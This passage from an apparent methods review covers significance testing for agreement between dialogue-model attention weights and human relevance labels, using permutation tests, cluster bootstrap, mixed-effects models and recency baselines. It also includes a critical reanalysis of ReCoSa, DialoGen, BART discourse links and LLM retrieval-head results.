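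The effect is clearest in contexts of two utterances, one of them relevant. If the relevant utterance has a weight of 0.7, the other must have 0.3, so the second observation adds no information. Pooling 300 such contexts gives 600 observations but only 300 independent comparisons. A two-sided test at the 0.05 level that treats all 600 as independent would reject a true null hypothesis about 17% of the time. For five-utterance contexts that all have the same number of relevant utterances, the rate is about 8%. If the number of relevant utterances varies a lot between conversations, the test can instead reject a true null hypothesis less than 5% of the time.

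Differences in context length distort the test more. In the earlier example, where attention was spread evenly over contexts of two and ten utterances, pooling produced a correlation of 0.40 although neither conversation showed any association. With 100 conversations of each length, the formula would give a $t$ above 15 and a p-value of practically zero.

Other fields have the same problem with repeated measurements of one person. *Feasibility of Gamified EEG Neurofeedback Combined with Adaptive Working-Memory Training*, a pilot study of older adults, first treated three measurements from each of 20 participants as 60 independent observations. It then added a repeated-measures correlation, which compares each person's measurements only with one another. *Repeated Measures Correlation* (Bakdash and Marusich, 2017) gives the degrees of freedom for this method as $N(k-1)-1$ for $N$ people with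 $k$ measurements each. The pilot study therefore has 39 degrees of freedom with this method, compared with 58 when the data are pooled.

Contexts also overlap when a study takes several responses from one recorded conversation, because the later contexts contain the earlier ones. Treating them as separate conversations would again overstate the sample size. The simplest solution is to use one response per conversation.

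### Shuffling within conversations

A permutation test repeats the counting from the opening example with random shuffles in place of a full list. Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-level block permutation*, explain that such a test may use only rearrangements that preserve the dependence in the data. For dialogue, this means moving labels within a conversation but never from an utterance in one conversation to an utterance in another. The procedure is short:

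1. Compute the AUC for each conversation and average the results.
2. In every conversation, reassign the labels to the utterances at random, keeping the number of relevant utterances the same. Leave the weights alone.
3. Compute the average AUC again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 $B$ times, for example 9,999 times, and count the number of repetitions, $b$, in which the shuffled average is at least as large as the real one.
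5. The one-sided p-value is $(b+1)/(B+1)$.

Software often reports $b/B$ instead, which can be zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that this makes false positives too common. With 20 shuffles and a threshold of 0.05, the false-positive rate is 2/21, or 9.5%. Adding 1 to both $b$ and $B$ corrects the error by counting the real arrangement as one of the possible ones.

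A few conversations can be enough to reach significance. If two contexts each have five utterances, one of them relevant, the relevant utterances can be arranged in 5 × 5 = 25 ways. A model that ranks both relevant utterances first therefore has a p-value of 1/25, or 0.04. If it ranks one of them second, three arrangements do at least as well, so the p-value is 3/25, or 0.12. With ten such contexts, there are almost ten million arrangements.

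Shuffling tests whether weights and labels are independent, which is a stricter condition than an average AUC of 0.5. For example, if the one relevant utterance in each five-utterance context gets the largest weight half of the time and the smallest weight the other half, the AUC averages 0.5, but its standard deviation across conversations is 0.50, compared with 0.35 for shuffled labels. A two-sided shuffling test would then give a significant result in about 17% of large studies, and a larger sample would not lower that rate.

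Yu and Hutson address this problem by dividing the coefficient by an estimate of its standard error, in the real data and every shuffle. In their simulations with one heavy-tailed distribution, the textbook test's false-positive rate rose from 6.3% to 7.3% as the sample grew from 10 to 200. Their corrected test stayed close to 5% across the distributions they tried. Researchers studying dialogue can apply the same correction by subtracting 0.5 from the average AUC and dividing by the standard error across conversations.

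Shuffling also destroys any pattern over time. Xie and Zhu (2026, *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*) studied pairs of unrelated series in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. With 2,000 values per series, the usual tests at the 0.05 level gave a significant rank correlation in about 94% of pairs. Free shuffling fails too, because it also treats the values as independent. With only 100 values per series, the standard deviation of rho was 0.47, compared with 0.10 for independent observations.

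Dialogue contexts are shorter and less regular than these series, but neighbouring utterances often share a topic, so high weights and relevance labels may both come in runs. Shuffling breaks up the runs and makes accidental agreement seem rarer than it is. The runs increase agreement in some conversations and reduce it in others, so their effects roughly cancel in the average, although the average still varies more than the shuffles suggest. The effect of recency remains in the average because it favours the latest utterances in every conversation.

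To keep the effect of position, researchers can exchange complete sets of labels between conversations with the same number of utterances, which Winkler and colleagues call exchanging whole blocks. Each set stays in order, so labels that tend to fall on the last turns still do. If the real average AUC is 0.70 and the average after exchanging labels is 0.66, position accounts for most of the agreement, and the test concerns only the remaining 0.04.

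### Resampling conversations and mixed-effects models

A cluster bootstrap gives a range of plausible values for the average AUC as well as a significance test. Researchers draw whole conversations at random, with replacement, until they have as many as in the original sample, then compute the average AUC. They repeat this perhaps 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the averages as a confidence interval. If the interval excludes 0.5, the result is significant at the 0.05 level (two-sided). Dependence between utterances in the same conversation doesn't invalidate the test, because those utterances stay together.

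The confidence interval accounts only for the sources of variation that the researchers resample. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, studied automatic scores for summaries that several systems wrote of the same documents. They used half of the systems and documents to compute a 95% interval for the correlation between these scores and human ratings, then checked whether the interval contained the correlation in the other half. It did 58% to 73% of the time when they resampled only the documents, and 82% to 98% of the time when they resampled both documents and systems.

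Deutsch and colleagues expect the interval to contain the second half's correlation 95% of the time. This target is too high because that correlation has random error of its own. If both halves are equally informative, a correct 95% interval should contain it only about 83% of the time. Resampling documents alone produces intervals that contain it less often than even this lower target.

In a dialogue study, conversations correspond to the documents, and separately trained copies of a model correspond to the systems. Resampling only the conversations gives a confidence interval for the correlation in one trained model. To make a claim about a type of model, researchers have to train several copies and resample those too.

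A mixed-effects model is a regression in which some coefficients vary between groups, here between conversations. For utterance $j$ of conversation $i$, one version is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{relevant}_{ij})}{1 - P(\text{relevant}_{ij})} = a_i + (\beta + b_i)\,w_{ij} + \gamma\, r_{ij} ,$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the attention weight, standardized within the conversation, and $r_{ij}$ is the utterance's closeness to the response. The intercept $a_i$ allows for conversations with many or few relevant utterances, and $b_i$ allows attention to be more informative in some conversations than in others. The test concerns $\beta$, the average effect of attention at a given position. If $\beta$ is 0.8 without the recency term and 0.1 with it, recency accounts for most of the apparent effect.

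The same equation can include utterance length and word overlap. Bakdash and Marusich warn that such models need more data than simpler methods and are harder to specify and interpret. Five utterances are too few to estimate $b_i$ precisely in any one conversation, so a study of short contexts may need many conversations to estimate how much $b_i$ varies.

### Testing against a baseline instead of zero

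Rejecting the hypothesis of no correlation is weak evidence that attention tracks human judgments, because even a trivial correlation is significant in a large enough sample. If AUC has a standard deviation of 0.30 across conversations, an average of 0.51 over 10,000 conversations is more than three standard errors above 0.5, with a two-sided p-value below 0.001. The model would still give more attention weight to a relevant utterance than to an irrelevant one only 51 times in 100.

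The result can also be significant because the model favors recent turns, even if it is insensitive to their content. A more useful null hypothesis is that the model does no better than the recency baseline on the same conversations. To test this, researchers calculate the difference in AUC between the model and the baseline for each conversation. They then randomly flip the signs of these differences many times and count how often the average is at least as large as the real one. Flipping a sign swaps the model's result with the baseline's, which should make no systematic difference if the two are equally good.

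The two null hypotheses can lead to opposite conclusions. If the AUC averages 0.70 across 200 conversations, with a standard deviation of 0.30, the average is more than nine standard errors above 0.5. If the recency baseline averages 0.66 and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.35, attention's advantage of 0.04 has a standard error of 0.025 and a two-sided p-value of about 0.11.

Some studies report one correlation for a whole dataset instead of one per conversation. If two scores share the same human labels, their correlations with those labels are dependent, and Williams' test takes this into account. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the two correlations with the labels and $r_{12}$ the correlation between the scores. Then

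$$t = (r_1 - r_2)\sqrt{\frac{(n-1)(1+r_{12})}{2K\frac{n-1}{n-3} + \frac{(r_1+r_2)^2}{4}(1-r_{12})^3}},$$

with $K = 1 - r_1^2 - r_2^2 - r_{12}^2 + 2r_1r_2r_{12}$ and $n-3$ degrees of freedom.

The test can detect a smaller difference between two scores' correlations with the labels when the scores agree more closely with each other (*A Semantically Motivated Approach to Compute ROUGE Scores*, 2017). For 200 observations and correlations of 0.40 and 0.35 with the labels, the two-sided p-value is 0.016 if the scores correlate with each other at 0.95, but 0.51 if they correlate at 0.30.

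In *Predictive Engagement*, Ghazarian, Weischedel and colleagues (2020) use a test for dependent correlations to evaluate automatic ratings of dialogue responses. On 600 query-response pairs, adding a measure of engagement to a measure of relevance raised the Pearson correlation with human ratings from 0.54 to 0.61. They report the improvement as significant, but wrongly describe the p-value as the probability of the null hypothesis.

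The comparison is the right one, but the 600 pairs were not independent, because they came from 300 queries, each with one generated and one human-written response. Resampling whole queries would have allowed for this dependence. Ghazarian and colleagues also tested for improvements within the generated and human-written sets separately, where each query has only one response. The correlation fell from 0.55 to 0.48 for the generated responses and rose from 0.14 to 0.36 for the human-written ones.

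Williams' test also tends to miss real differences when correlations are moderate. Deutsch and colleagues compared a standard metric for scoring summaries with a version that ignored some of the words, and the test almost never detected the difference. They also reanalysed 231 comparisons between translation metrics whose correlations with human ratings averaged 0.9. The test found 81 significant differences, but only 3 after they lowered the average correlation to 0.6. A permutation test that swaps the two metrics' scores performed better on summaries, and *Trained MT Metrics Learn to Cope with Machine-translated References* (2023) uses it for machine translation.

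### Choosing the best of many heads and labels

A p-value of 0.05 is not convincing if researchers tried many combinations of attention head and relevance definition before finding it. The original Transformer's decoder has 48 self-attention heads, so three definitions would make 144 combinations. If none had any real association and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be $1 - 0.95^{144}$, or 99.9%.

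With 200 conversations and a standard deviation of 0.30, chance alone would typically give the best of the 144 combinations an average AUC of about 0.56 and a one-sided p-value of about 0.004. Heads in the same model tend to resemble one another, so the actual inflation would be somewhat smaller.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/144, or 0.00035. A permutation test with 999 shuffles cannot produce a p-value below 0.001, so researchers would need at least 2,879 shuffles to reach the corrected threshold. Computing p-values as $b/B$ is especially harmful here because it can produce p-values of exactly zero, which no correction can remove. Phipson and Smyth calculate that 30,000 tests with 1,000 shuffles each would produce about 30 such p-values when no real effects exist. Textbook formulas also become less reliable at strict thresholds.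 *Evaluation of statistical approaches for association testing in noisy drug screening data* found that these formulas could produce far too many false positives in samples of up to 500, and recommends permutation tests by default.

Bonferroni is too strict when the tests are correlated, as they are for similar heads. Instead, researchers can apply each shuffle to all heads at once and record the highest average AUC. The p-value for the best head is then the proportion of these maxima that are at least as large as its real average AUC, with 1 added to both counts as before. If there are several definitions of relevance, each shuffle should keep an utterance's labels together. *Correction of the significance level when attempting multiple transformations* considers the similar case of trying several cutoffs for one variable. In its simulations, a permutation method kept the false-positive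 rate at 5%.

A simpler approach is to split the conversations into two halves, pick the best head and definition of relevance on the first half, and run a single test on the second. A head that reached an AUC of 0.56 by luck would have an expected AUC of 0.50 on the second half. Each conversation must stay entirely within one half, and splitting the data leaves a smaller sample for the final test.

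The same applies to less obvious choices, such as whether to sum or average token weights. Ghazarian and colleagues tried three ways of combining their two scores and reported the one with the highest correlation. Choosing among so few options probably has only a small effect, but their significance test does not account for it.

### Reading a non-significant result

The earlier comparison with the recency baseline was inconclusive (p = 0.11). The 95% confidence interval for the model's advantage runs from −0.01 to 0.09, so the data are compatible with both no advantage and a useful one.

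Power is the probability that a test finds a significant result when an effect of a given size exists. If researchers decide beforehand that an advantage of 0.05 would matter, the test with 200 conversations has a power of only 52%. For a power of 80% in a two-sided test at 0.05, the required number of conversations is approximately

$$N = \left(\frac{2.8\, s}{\delta}\right)^2 ,$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences and $\delta$ the smallest difference that matters. With $s = 0.35$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this gives 385. For an advantage of 0.02, it gives 2,401.

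Studies with unreliable labels need more conversations. By the attenuation formula, a reliability of 0.514, the kappa of the ReCoSa labels, reduces an association to about 72% of its true size, so a study that relies on one annotator needs roughly twice as many conversations. A larger sample can also support a negative conclusion. If the average advantage over recency in 10,000 conversations is 0.002, the confidence interval runs from about −0.005 to 0.009, which rules out an advantage of 0.02.

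For a single correlation, the standard interval comes from the Fisher transformation:

$$\tanh\!\left(\operatorname{arctanh}(r) \pm 1.96\,\frac{c}{\sqrt{n-b}}\right).$$

Deutsch and colleagues give the constants $b = 3$ and $c = \sqrt{1 + r^2/2}$ for Spearman's rho, and $b = 4$ and $c = \sqrt{0.437}$ for Kendall's tau. In the five-utterance example, where rho is 0.29, the interval runs from −0.81 to 0.94. With so few observations and tied labels, this interval is only a rough guide, but its width shows how little we can conclude from one conversation. The cluster bootstrap is more suitable for coefficients averaged over conversations, because an average of correlations is not itself a correlation.

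Farzi and Dietz use a fixed cutoff instead. They write that significance tests do not apply to rank correlations or kappa, and they treat differences of 0.005 or less between rank correlations as not significant. Tests and intervals for these measures do exist. When 35 search systems were ranked by GPT-4o's labels and by human labels, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.985, with a Fisher interval of about 0.965 to 0.994. LLaMA-3.3-70B's correlation of 0.993 lies inside that interval, although the difference of 0.008 between the two models exceeds the cutoff. A paired test that resamples the queries and the search systems might still find a difference, since both models labelled the same passages.

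## What studies of dialogue models have measured

Few researchers seem to have measured how well attention weights in a dialogue model agree with human judgments of relevance. The most direct test, which Zhang and colleagues published with ReCoSa in 2019, used human labels, three models and a ranking measure. Several later papers make similar claims based on example conversations. Recent work on large language models compares attention with labelled evidence in long chat histories and finds much closer agreement.

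### ReCoSa and two older models

Zhang and colleagues ranked the utterances by each model's attention weights and calculated precision and recall for the top 1, 3, 5 and 10. They compared ReCoSa with HRAN and Tian and colleagues' model, whose cosine weights have no trainable parameters. All figures are percentages, and the ReCoSa rows show the lowest and highest values among its six heads.

| | P@1 | R@1 | P@3 | R@3 | P@5 | R@5 | P@10 | R@10 |
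|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine weights | 35.20 | 29.73 | 24.27 | 51.49 | 21.61 | 71.76 | 17.45 | 97.17 |
| HRAN | 22.88 | 15.56 | 24.13 | 46.22 | 22.78 | 66.22 | 21.05 | 91.11 |
| ReCoSa, lowest | 17.32 | 12.79 | 24.23 | 50.00 | 23.92 | 73.84 | 22.01 | 95.35 |
| ReCoSa, highest | 29.92 | 22.09 | 26.20 | 54.07 | 24.67 | 76.16 | 22.55 | 97.67 |

The cosine weights have the highest precision at 1, while ReCoSa's best head has the highest precision at 3, by about two percentage points. Zhang and colleagues call the latter result "significantly better" and conclude that the utterances ReCoSa detects agree closely with human judgments. Yet even for this head, annotators had marked almost three quarters of the utterances ranked in the top three as unrelated to the response.

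Zhang and colleagues attribute the cosine weights' success at rank 1 to the post, which annotators marked as relevant in about 80% of contexts. But they say in a footnote that they excluded the post from this analysis because the cosine weights always rank it first. The figures are consistent with the footnote, since including the post would give the cosine weights a precision at 1 of about 80%, not 35%. The post therefore cannot explain the result. Among the earlier utterances, the one most similar to the post was relevant to the response more often than any ReCoSa head's top-ranked utterance.

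The analysis was meant to test whether ReCoSa produces better replies because it detects the relevant utterances. The cosine model is a counterexample, because it had the best precision at 1 but its replies did worse against ReCoSa's than HRAN's did. Annotators who compared replies side by side preferred ReCoSa's to the cosine model's in 34.5% of cases and the cosine model's in 8.6%. Against HRAN, the figures were 24.1% and 13.8%. Zhang and colleagues describe a sample of 300 contexts, but all four percentages are whole multiples of 1/58, so they may reflect only 58 comparisons per model.

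### Recomputing the comparison

The results in this part are arithmetic on the published percentages. Zhang and colleagues did not publish the underlying counts.

All the F1 values in the published table are half of what the formula $2PR/(P+R)$ gives, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. For the cosine weights at rank 1, the table has 16.12 and the formula gives 32.2. Every model's score is halved, so the error does not change their order.

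A more serious problem is that the three models do not seem to have been tested on the same data. Precision and recall at $k$ have the same numerator, the number of relevant utterances in the top $k$, which cancels out when one is divided by the other:

$$\frac{P@k}{R@k} = \frac{\text{relevant utterances}}{\text{utterances in the top } k} .$$

This ratio does not depend on how a model ranks the utterances, so it should be the same for all models tested on the same labels. At $k = 1$, it equals the average number of relevant utterances per context. But it is 1.35 for all six ReCoSa heads, 1.47 for HRAN and 1.18 for the cosine weights.

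The samples also seem to be smaller than the 500 contexts that the annotators labelled. With 500 contexts, precision at 1 must be a multiple of 0.2%, but HRAN's figure and five of ReCoSa's six are not. The smallest counts that reproduce every precision and recall value are 127 contexts with 172 relevant utterances for ReCoSa, and 153 contexts with 225 for HRAN. The first two figures for the cosine weights fit 125 contexts with 148 relevant utterances, or the same multiple of both, including all 500 contexts with 592. Their recall at 3, 5 and 10 doesn't fit either 148 or 592 relevant utterances.

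| | Contexts | Relevant utterances | Hits at rank 1 | Base rate (at most) | P@1 / base rate | P@3 / base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine weights | 125 or a multiple | 148 or a multiple | 44 or a multiple | 18.0% | 1.96 | 1.35 |
| HRAN | 153 | 225 | 35 | 23.1% | 0.99 | 1.04 |
| ReCoSa, highest | 127 | 172 | 38 | 23.1% | 1.30 | 1.13 |

The base rate is the share of all ranked utterances that are relevant. The table gives P@10/R@10, which is an upper limit on the base rate because a few long contexts have more than ten utterances. For ReCoSa, the true base rate is probably between 19% and 23%.

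On these counts, most of the differences between models are within sampling error. ReCoSa's best head beats HRAN at rank 1 by 7.0 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3 and a two-sided p-value of 0.18. The difference at rank 3, which Zhang and colleagues call significant, is 2.1 points (93 hits among 355 utterances against 104 among 431), with a standard error of about 3.1. At rank 1, only the cosine weights' lead over HRAN, 12.3 points (p = 0.02), exceeds sampling error. These tests treat the samples as separate. If the models shared some contexts, a paired test on those contexts would be more sensitive. At these sample sizes, an unpaired comparison of ReCoSa and HRAN could reliably detect only a difference of about 15 points or more.

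HRAN's top-ranked utterance was relevant at about the base rate of 23%. ReCoSa's six heads averaged 24.4%. The best head had 38 hits, compared with 29 expected at the base rate, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.04. But this head was picked from the six after the results were known, and a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value of 0.008.

Even the base rate may be too low a standard. Zhang and colleagues do not explain why there are 127 contexts, but they may have kept only those with at least one relevant utterance besides the post, since recall is undefined for the others. If so, any ranking would be right on a context with only one utterance before the post, because that utterance must be relevant. Given the context lengths that the published figures imply, a random choice would then be right at least 25% of the time, and about 30% of the time with a plausible mix of lengths,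 which is close to the 29.9% that ReCoSa's best head scored.

The results for longer lists are also less favourable to ReCoSa than they appear. Its top-three lists contain nearly half of all the ranked utterances, so a random ranking would put about half of the relevant ones in the top three. The best head's lists contain 54% of them. The cosine weights' top-three lists contain only about 38% of all the utterances but 51% of the relevant ones. Zhang and colleagues write that the cosine weights do poorly on F1 at 3, 5 and 10 because they miss relevant utterances that do not resemble the post. However, the cosine weights' top-ten lists contain 97.2% of the relevant utterances, about the same as those of ReCoSa's heads. The cosine weights have lower precision at 10 mainly because their sample contains fewer relevant utterances.

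Unreliable labels could explain part of ReCoSa's weak result. Correcting for disagreement between annotators would raise the best head's advantage over the base rate from 7 points to about 10, but the heads' average would still be close to the base rate.

### Average distance from the response

Zhang and colleagues also measured how far back each model's attention reaches. For a context of $N$ utterances with weights $w_i$, numbered from the oldest, they compute

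$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{N-i+1}{N+1}\, w_i ,$$

which is larger when more of the weight is on early utterances. The human labels gave 0.399, ReCoSa 0.477 and HRAN 0.291. Zhang and colleagues take ReCoSa's closer value as evidence that it captures distant dependencies as people do.

Equal weights give exactly 0.5 for a context of any length. ReCoSa's average is therefore closer to this value (a difference of 0.023) than to the annotators' average (0.078). Equal weights would also come slightly closer to the annotators' average than HRAN does. The result still suggests that ReCoSa is less biased towards recent utterances than HRAN, and reducing that bias was one of the reasons for designing ReCoSa.

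Average distance is weak evidence of whether ReCoSa finds the right utterances, because very different weights can have the same average. In a context of three utterances, the distances are 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25. If an annotator marks the first and third as equally relevant and a model puts all its weight on the second, both have an average distance of 0.50, although they have no utterance in common. The human figure is also hard to interpret because the paper does not explain how yes-or-no labels became weights that add up to 1, or whether they include the post.

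### Claims based on example conversations

In their 2020 paper on topical relevance, Zhang and colleagues again report that their model's results are consistent with human understanding, but this time they give no measure of agreement. Their evidence is two conversations with the models' replies and a list of the ten most typical words for each topic. The topics from the Chinese customer-service log make sense, with separate ones for invoices, refunds and delivery. Those from the Ubuntu conversations mostly do not, and the word "cover" is among the top ten for five of the eight. Zhang and colleagues attribute one good reply about a network problem to a topic that supplies words such as "restart", "dhcp" and "router", but only "restart" is in the lists.

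In *DialoGen*, Dey, Desarkar and colleagues (2022) claim that their model's relevance scores agree well with human cognition. The model predicts a vector for the next utterance, scores every earlier utterance against this prediction, and turns the scores into attention weights. A language model writes the reply from a summary vector and a few of the earlier utterances, including some that the weights select. Training adjusts the weights so that the weighted mixture of utterances predicts the words of the reference response, without using any labels of which utterances are relevant.

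The argument that DialoGen agrees with human cognition consists of an analogy and an example. The analogy is between DialoGen's processing and three steps psycholinguists distinguish in conversation: understanding the other speaker, planning a reply and producing it. Many systems that read a context, summarize it internally and generate text would fit this description, whichever utterances they weight most.

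The example is a conversation in a hat shop. The table gives the weights after three of its turns.

| Turn | Utterance | After turn 9 | After turn 10 | After turn 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer remarks on the many winter hats | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Seller asks about her favourite colour | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 3 | Customer says red | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 4 | Seller hands her a hat | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
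| 5 | Customer asks to try it on | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 6 | Seller agrees | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 7 | Customer asks for a mirror | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 8 | Seller points to one | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 9 | Customer asks if it suits her | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 10 | Seller says she looks nice | – | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| 11 | Customer asks how much it costs | – | – | 1.00 |

Dey and colleagues point to the weights after turn 10, which are largest on turns 1, 3, 4 and 10, the utterances they consider key. The model's reply is a question about the hat's price. Their introduction uses turn 11 of the same conversation to show why a model needs distant context, since "it" refers to the hats, which only the first turn names. But after turn 11, the first turn has a weight of 0.00. The question has a weight of 1.00, which Dey and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model recognizes that an answer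 should follow. An annotator might also mark only the question as relevant to a reply that gives a price, though the weights still do not reflect the dependency on the first turn that the paper presents as its motivation.

A simpler explanation, based on the other columns, is that the weights may partly reflect the type of sentence instead of its relevance. After turn 9, which is a question, all the weight is on the four questions asked so far, including the one about a favourite colour. After turn 10, which is a statement, 95% of the weight is on utterances that are not questions. One conversation is not enough to settle this or to establish agreement with human cognition. Dey and colleagues describe the scores as only a soft indicator of importance.

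They also tested whether the selected utterances lead to better replies. Each version of DialoGen in this test used four earlier utterances, chosen in different ways:

| Utterances used | BLEU-4 | METEOR | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four with the largest weights | 10.54 | 16.04 | 0.214 |
| Two with the largest weights, two most recent | 11.07 | 16.40 | 0.223 |
| Four most recent | 11.02 | 16.41 | 0.227 |

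BLEU-4 and METEOR measure overlap with the reference response, and the last column measures variety. Using the four most recent utterances gave better results than using the four highest-weighted ones on all ten of the paper's measures. Both versions used the same utterances in the 54% of test cases with four or fewer earlier utterances, so any effect of the selection comes from the other 46%.

This result does not prove that the weights are wrong. The language model in DialoGen had been pretrained on the most recent utterances, and Dey and colleagues note that leaving out the post can make a reply inconsistent. The mixed version is a fairer test because it always includes the last two turns. Compared with using the four most recent utterances, it did better on six measures, tied on one and did worse on three, mostly by tiny margins.

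Selection was more useful in dialogue state tracking, where a system keeps a record of what the user has asked for, such as a restaurant's price range. Replacing two of the last four utterances with two selected ones raised one tracking model's accuracy from 51.91% to 52.67%, compared with 52.97% for the full history. A second model's accuracy rose from 52.39% to 52.82%, compared with 53.01%. In both cases, the selected utterances gave about 70% of the improvement that the full history gave. The results don't include a comparison with two earlier utterances picked at random, which might also raise accuracy.

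Shen and colleagues had human labels that they could have compared numerically with their model's attention weights, but they did not do so. They instead chart the weights for one conversation, in which two utterances stand out. One of these is the post, the most recent utterance, which a recency baseline would also rank first.

Training the attention weights towards pseudo labels from a similarity model raised the replies' scores on all six automatic measures, in both Chinese and English. On the Chinese customer-service data, BLEU-2 rose only slightly, from 6.99 to 7.13, but similarity to the reference response, measured with averaged word vectors, rose from 66.1 to 74.0. On the English Ubuntu data, BLEU-2 rose from 4.02 to 7.35. These gains show that the pseudo labels were useful for training, but they don't show whether the resulting weights match human judgments.

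### Published rank correlations

Few studies appear to report rank correlations between utterance weights and human relevance labels. Zheng and colleagues report the closest result, a rho of 0.67, but they compare learned utterance weights with pseudo labels that favour the post. Xing and Gulla's distraction test produces a ratio of average weights, not a correlation.

Tom Young's doctoral thesis, *From Knowledge Augmentation to Multi-tasking*, reports rank correlations between attention and a human signal for words rather than utterances. Its dialogue model receives the text of a spoken message and acoustic features of each word. Young added up the attention each word received over the whole response and divided it by the average for the message, which removes the effect of message length. He then correlated the result with the word's spoken duration and loudness, scaled in the same way.

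| | Duration, Spearman's rho | Loudness, Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP (acted conversations) | 0.384 | 0.128 |
| MELD (dialogue from *Friends*) | 0.334 | 0.069 |

Duration accounts for about 15% of the variation in attention ranks in the first dataset and 11% in the second. Part of this could be due to word length. The model also receives acoustic features of each word, so it may have learned to give more weight to words that sound stressed. That would be useful, but it is different from finding the important words in the text. Comparing the model with Young's text-only version would separate the two, but the thesis gives correlations only for the model with audio.

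### Attention heads and links between utterances

*Discourse Structure Extraction from Pre-Trained and Fine-Tuned Language Models in Dialogues* (Li, Huber and colleagues, 2023) compared attention with links that human annotators had marked between parts of a conversation. The data, the STAC corpus, consists of chats between players of an online game. Annotators divided the chats into short units, mostly clauses, and linked each unit to the one it responds to or continues. These links are more specific than relevance labels. For example, they connect an answer to its question or an acknowledgment to the statement it acknowledges.

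Li and colleagues used BART, a pretrained language model whose encoder has 192 attention heads. For each head, they averaged the attention weights between the tokens of each pair of units, removed links to later units, and found the tree of links with the largest total weight. To choose a head without using the labels, they picked the one whose tree had the highest average weight per link. Their baseline linked every unit to the one immediately before it.

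| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Each unit linked to the previous one | 56.8 |
| BART, one head for all conversations | 56.6 |
| BART, best-supported head for each conversation | 56.4 |
| BART trained to put shuffled utterances in order | 57.2 |
| Head chosen with a few labelled conversations | 59.3 |
| Best parser trained on the labels | 73.8 |

BART's attention scores an F1 of 56.6 against the annotators' links, slightly below a recency baseline that ignores the text. Without that comparison, the score would suggest substantial agreement, so this is the clearest case in which a recency baseline changes the conclusion. BART's attention can find some of the distant links, while the baseline misses them all, but it makes more errors on nearby links.

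Li and colleagues chose the attention head using a few labelled conversations from separate validation data, so the improvement to 59.3 did not come from picking the best head on the test set. The improvement is still modest, and each score has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points because the test set has only about 100 conversations and 1,000 links. The standard error would be larger if errors cluster within conversations. A paired comparison with the baseline would be more precise.

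The study used the encoder's attention, which connects the units of a conversation with one another but does not produce a reply. The result therefore does not transfer directly to the weights a model uses to generate replies. In preliminary tests, DialoGPT and DialogLM, two models pretrained on conversations, did worse than BART, so pretraining on dialogue did not by itself bring attention closer to the annotators' links.

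### Large language models and long chat histories

The strongest agreement comes from a study of large language models. In *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for attention heads that focus on the evidence needed to answer a question. One of their datasets was LongMemEval, a benchmark for the long-term memory of chat assistants, which gives a model a very long chat history and a question about it. Labels identify the passages containing the evidence.

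For a head $h$, a question $q$ and a passage $d$, the score is

$$s_h(q, d) = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{t \in q} \sum_{u \in d} A_h(t \to u),$$

where $A_h(t \to u)$ is the attention weight from token $t$ of the question to token $u$ of the passage. This is the sum of the weights over the passage, averaged over the words of the question. Zhang, Yin and colleagues used 70 labelled examples from LongMemEval to find the heads that put the most weight on the evidence. They kept 16 heads for the smaller models and 32 for the largest, or 1% to 2% of the total, and ranked passages by the average score of these heads.

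They also corrected for the weight a passage receives regardless of the question, by computing the scores again with "N/A" in place of the question and subtracting these from the original scores. Suppose a long passage near the start of the history scores 0.30 with the real question and 0.28 with "N/A", while a short one scores 0.12 and 0.02. The long passage ranks first before the correction, but the short one ranks first afterwards, by 0.10 to 0.02. The subtraction should remove much of the effect of attention sinks, position and passage length. Researchers could do the same with shorter dialogues by replacing the post with a neutral utterance.

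The table gives the percentage of labelled evidence found among the ten highest-ranked passages. The last three methods do not use the language model, so their results are the same in every column.

| Ranking method | Llama 3.2, 3B | Llama 3.1, 8B | Llama 3.1, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, selected heads | 86.1 | 91.8 | 88.3 |
| Attention, all heads | 78.8 | 85.3 | 58.2 |
| Asking the model to rank passages | 3.8 | 9.0 | 49.0 |
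| Contriever (text vectors) | 79.2 | 79.2 | 79.2 |
| Stella (text vectors) | 77.6 | 77.6 | 77.6 |
| BM25 (shared words) | 67.5 | 67.5 | 67.5 |

Ranking passages by attention from the selected heads recovered 19 to 24 percentage points more of the evidence than BM25, which ranks passages by the words they share with the question. Simple word matching therefore cannot explain the agreement. Ranking by attention also did far better than asking the models to rank the passages, at least for histories this long.

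The results depend heavily on which heads are used. Averaging over all heads worked fairly well in the two smaller models, but in the 70-billion-parameter model it found less evidence than BM25. Two reasonable selection methods can also pick different heads. An earlier method selects heads that attend to a word in the context while the model copies it into an answer. In the 8-billion-parameter model, only 8 of that method's top 32 heads were also among the top 32 for attention to labelled evidence.

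These results show that labels can be used to find heads that track the evidence, which is a weaker claim than that a model's attention as a whole tracks it. The comparison on LongMemEval also favours the selected heads, because the 70 examples used to choose them came from the same benchmark. CLIPPER, a set of claims about books, is a better test because Zhang, Yin and colleagues used the same heads there without choosing new ones. The top five passages ranked by the selected heads contained 94.6% to 98.2% of the evidence, compared with 86.1% to 95.4% for all heads and 83.7% for BM25. The heads therefore seem to respond to evidence in general, not just to some peculiarity of LongMemEval.

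Agreement is easier to reach on LongMemEval than on the customer-service data. LongMemEval's questions have definite answers and its labels mark the passages that contain them, whereas ReCoSa's annotators had to decide whether an utterance was "related" to one of many possible replies. The scores also use only attention from the question. Like static attention, they are fixed before the model starts its answer, so they don't measure which passages it attends to while answering.

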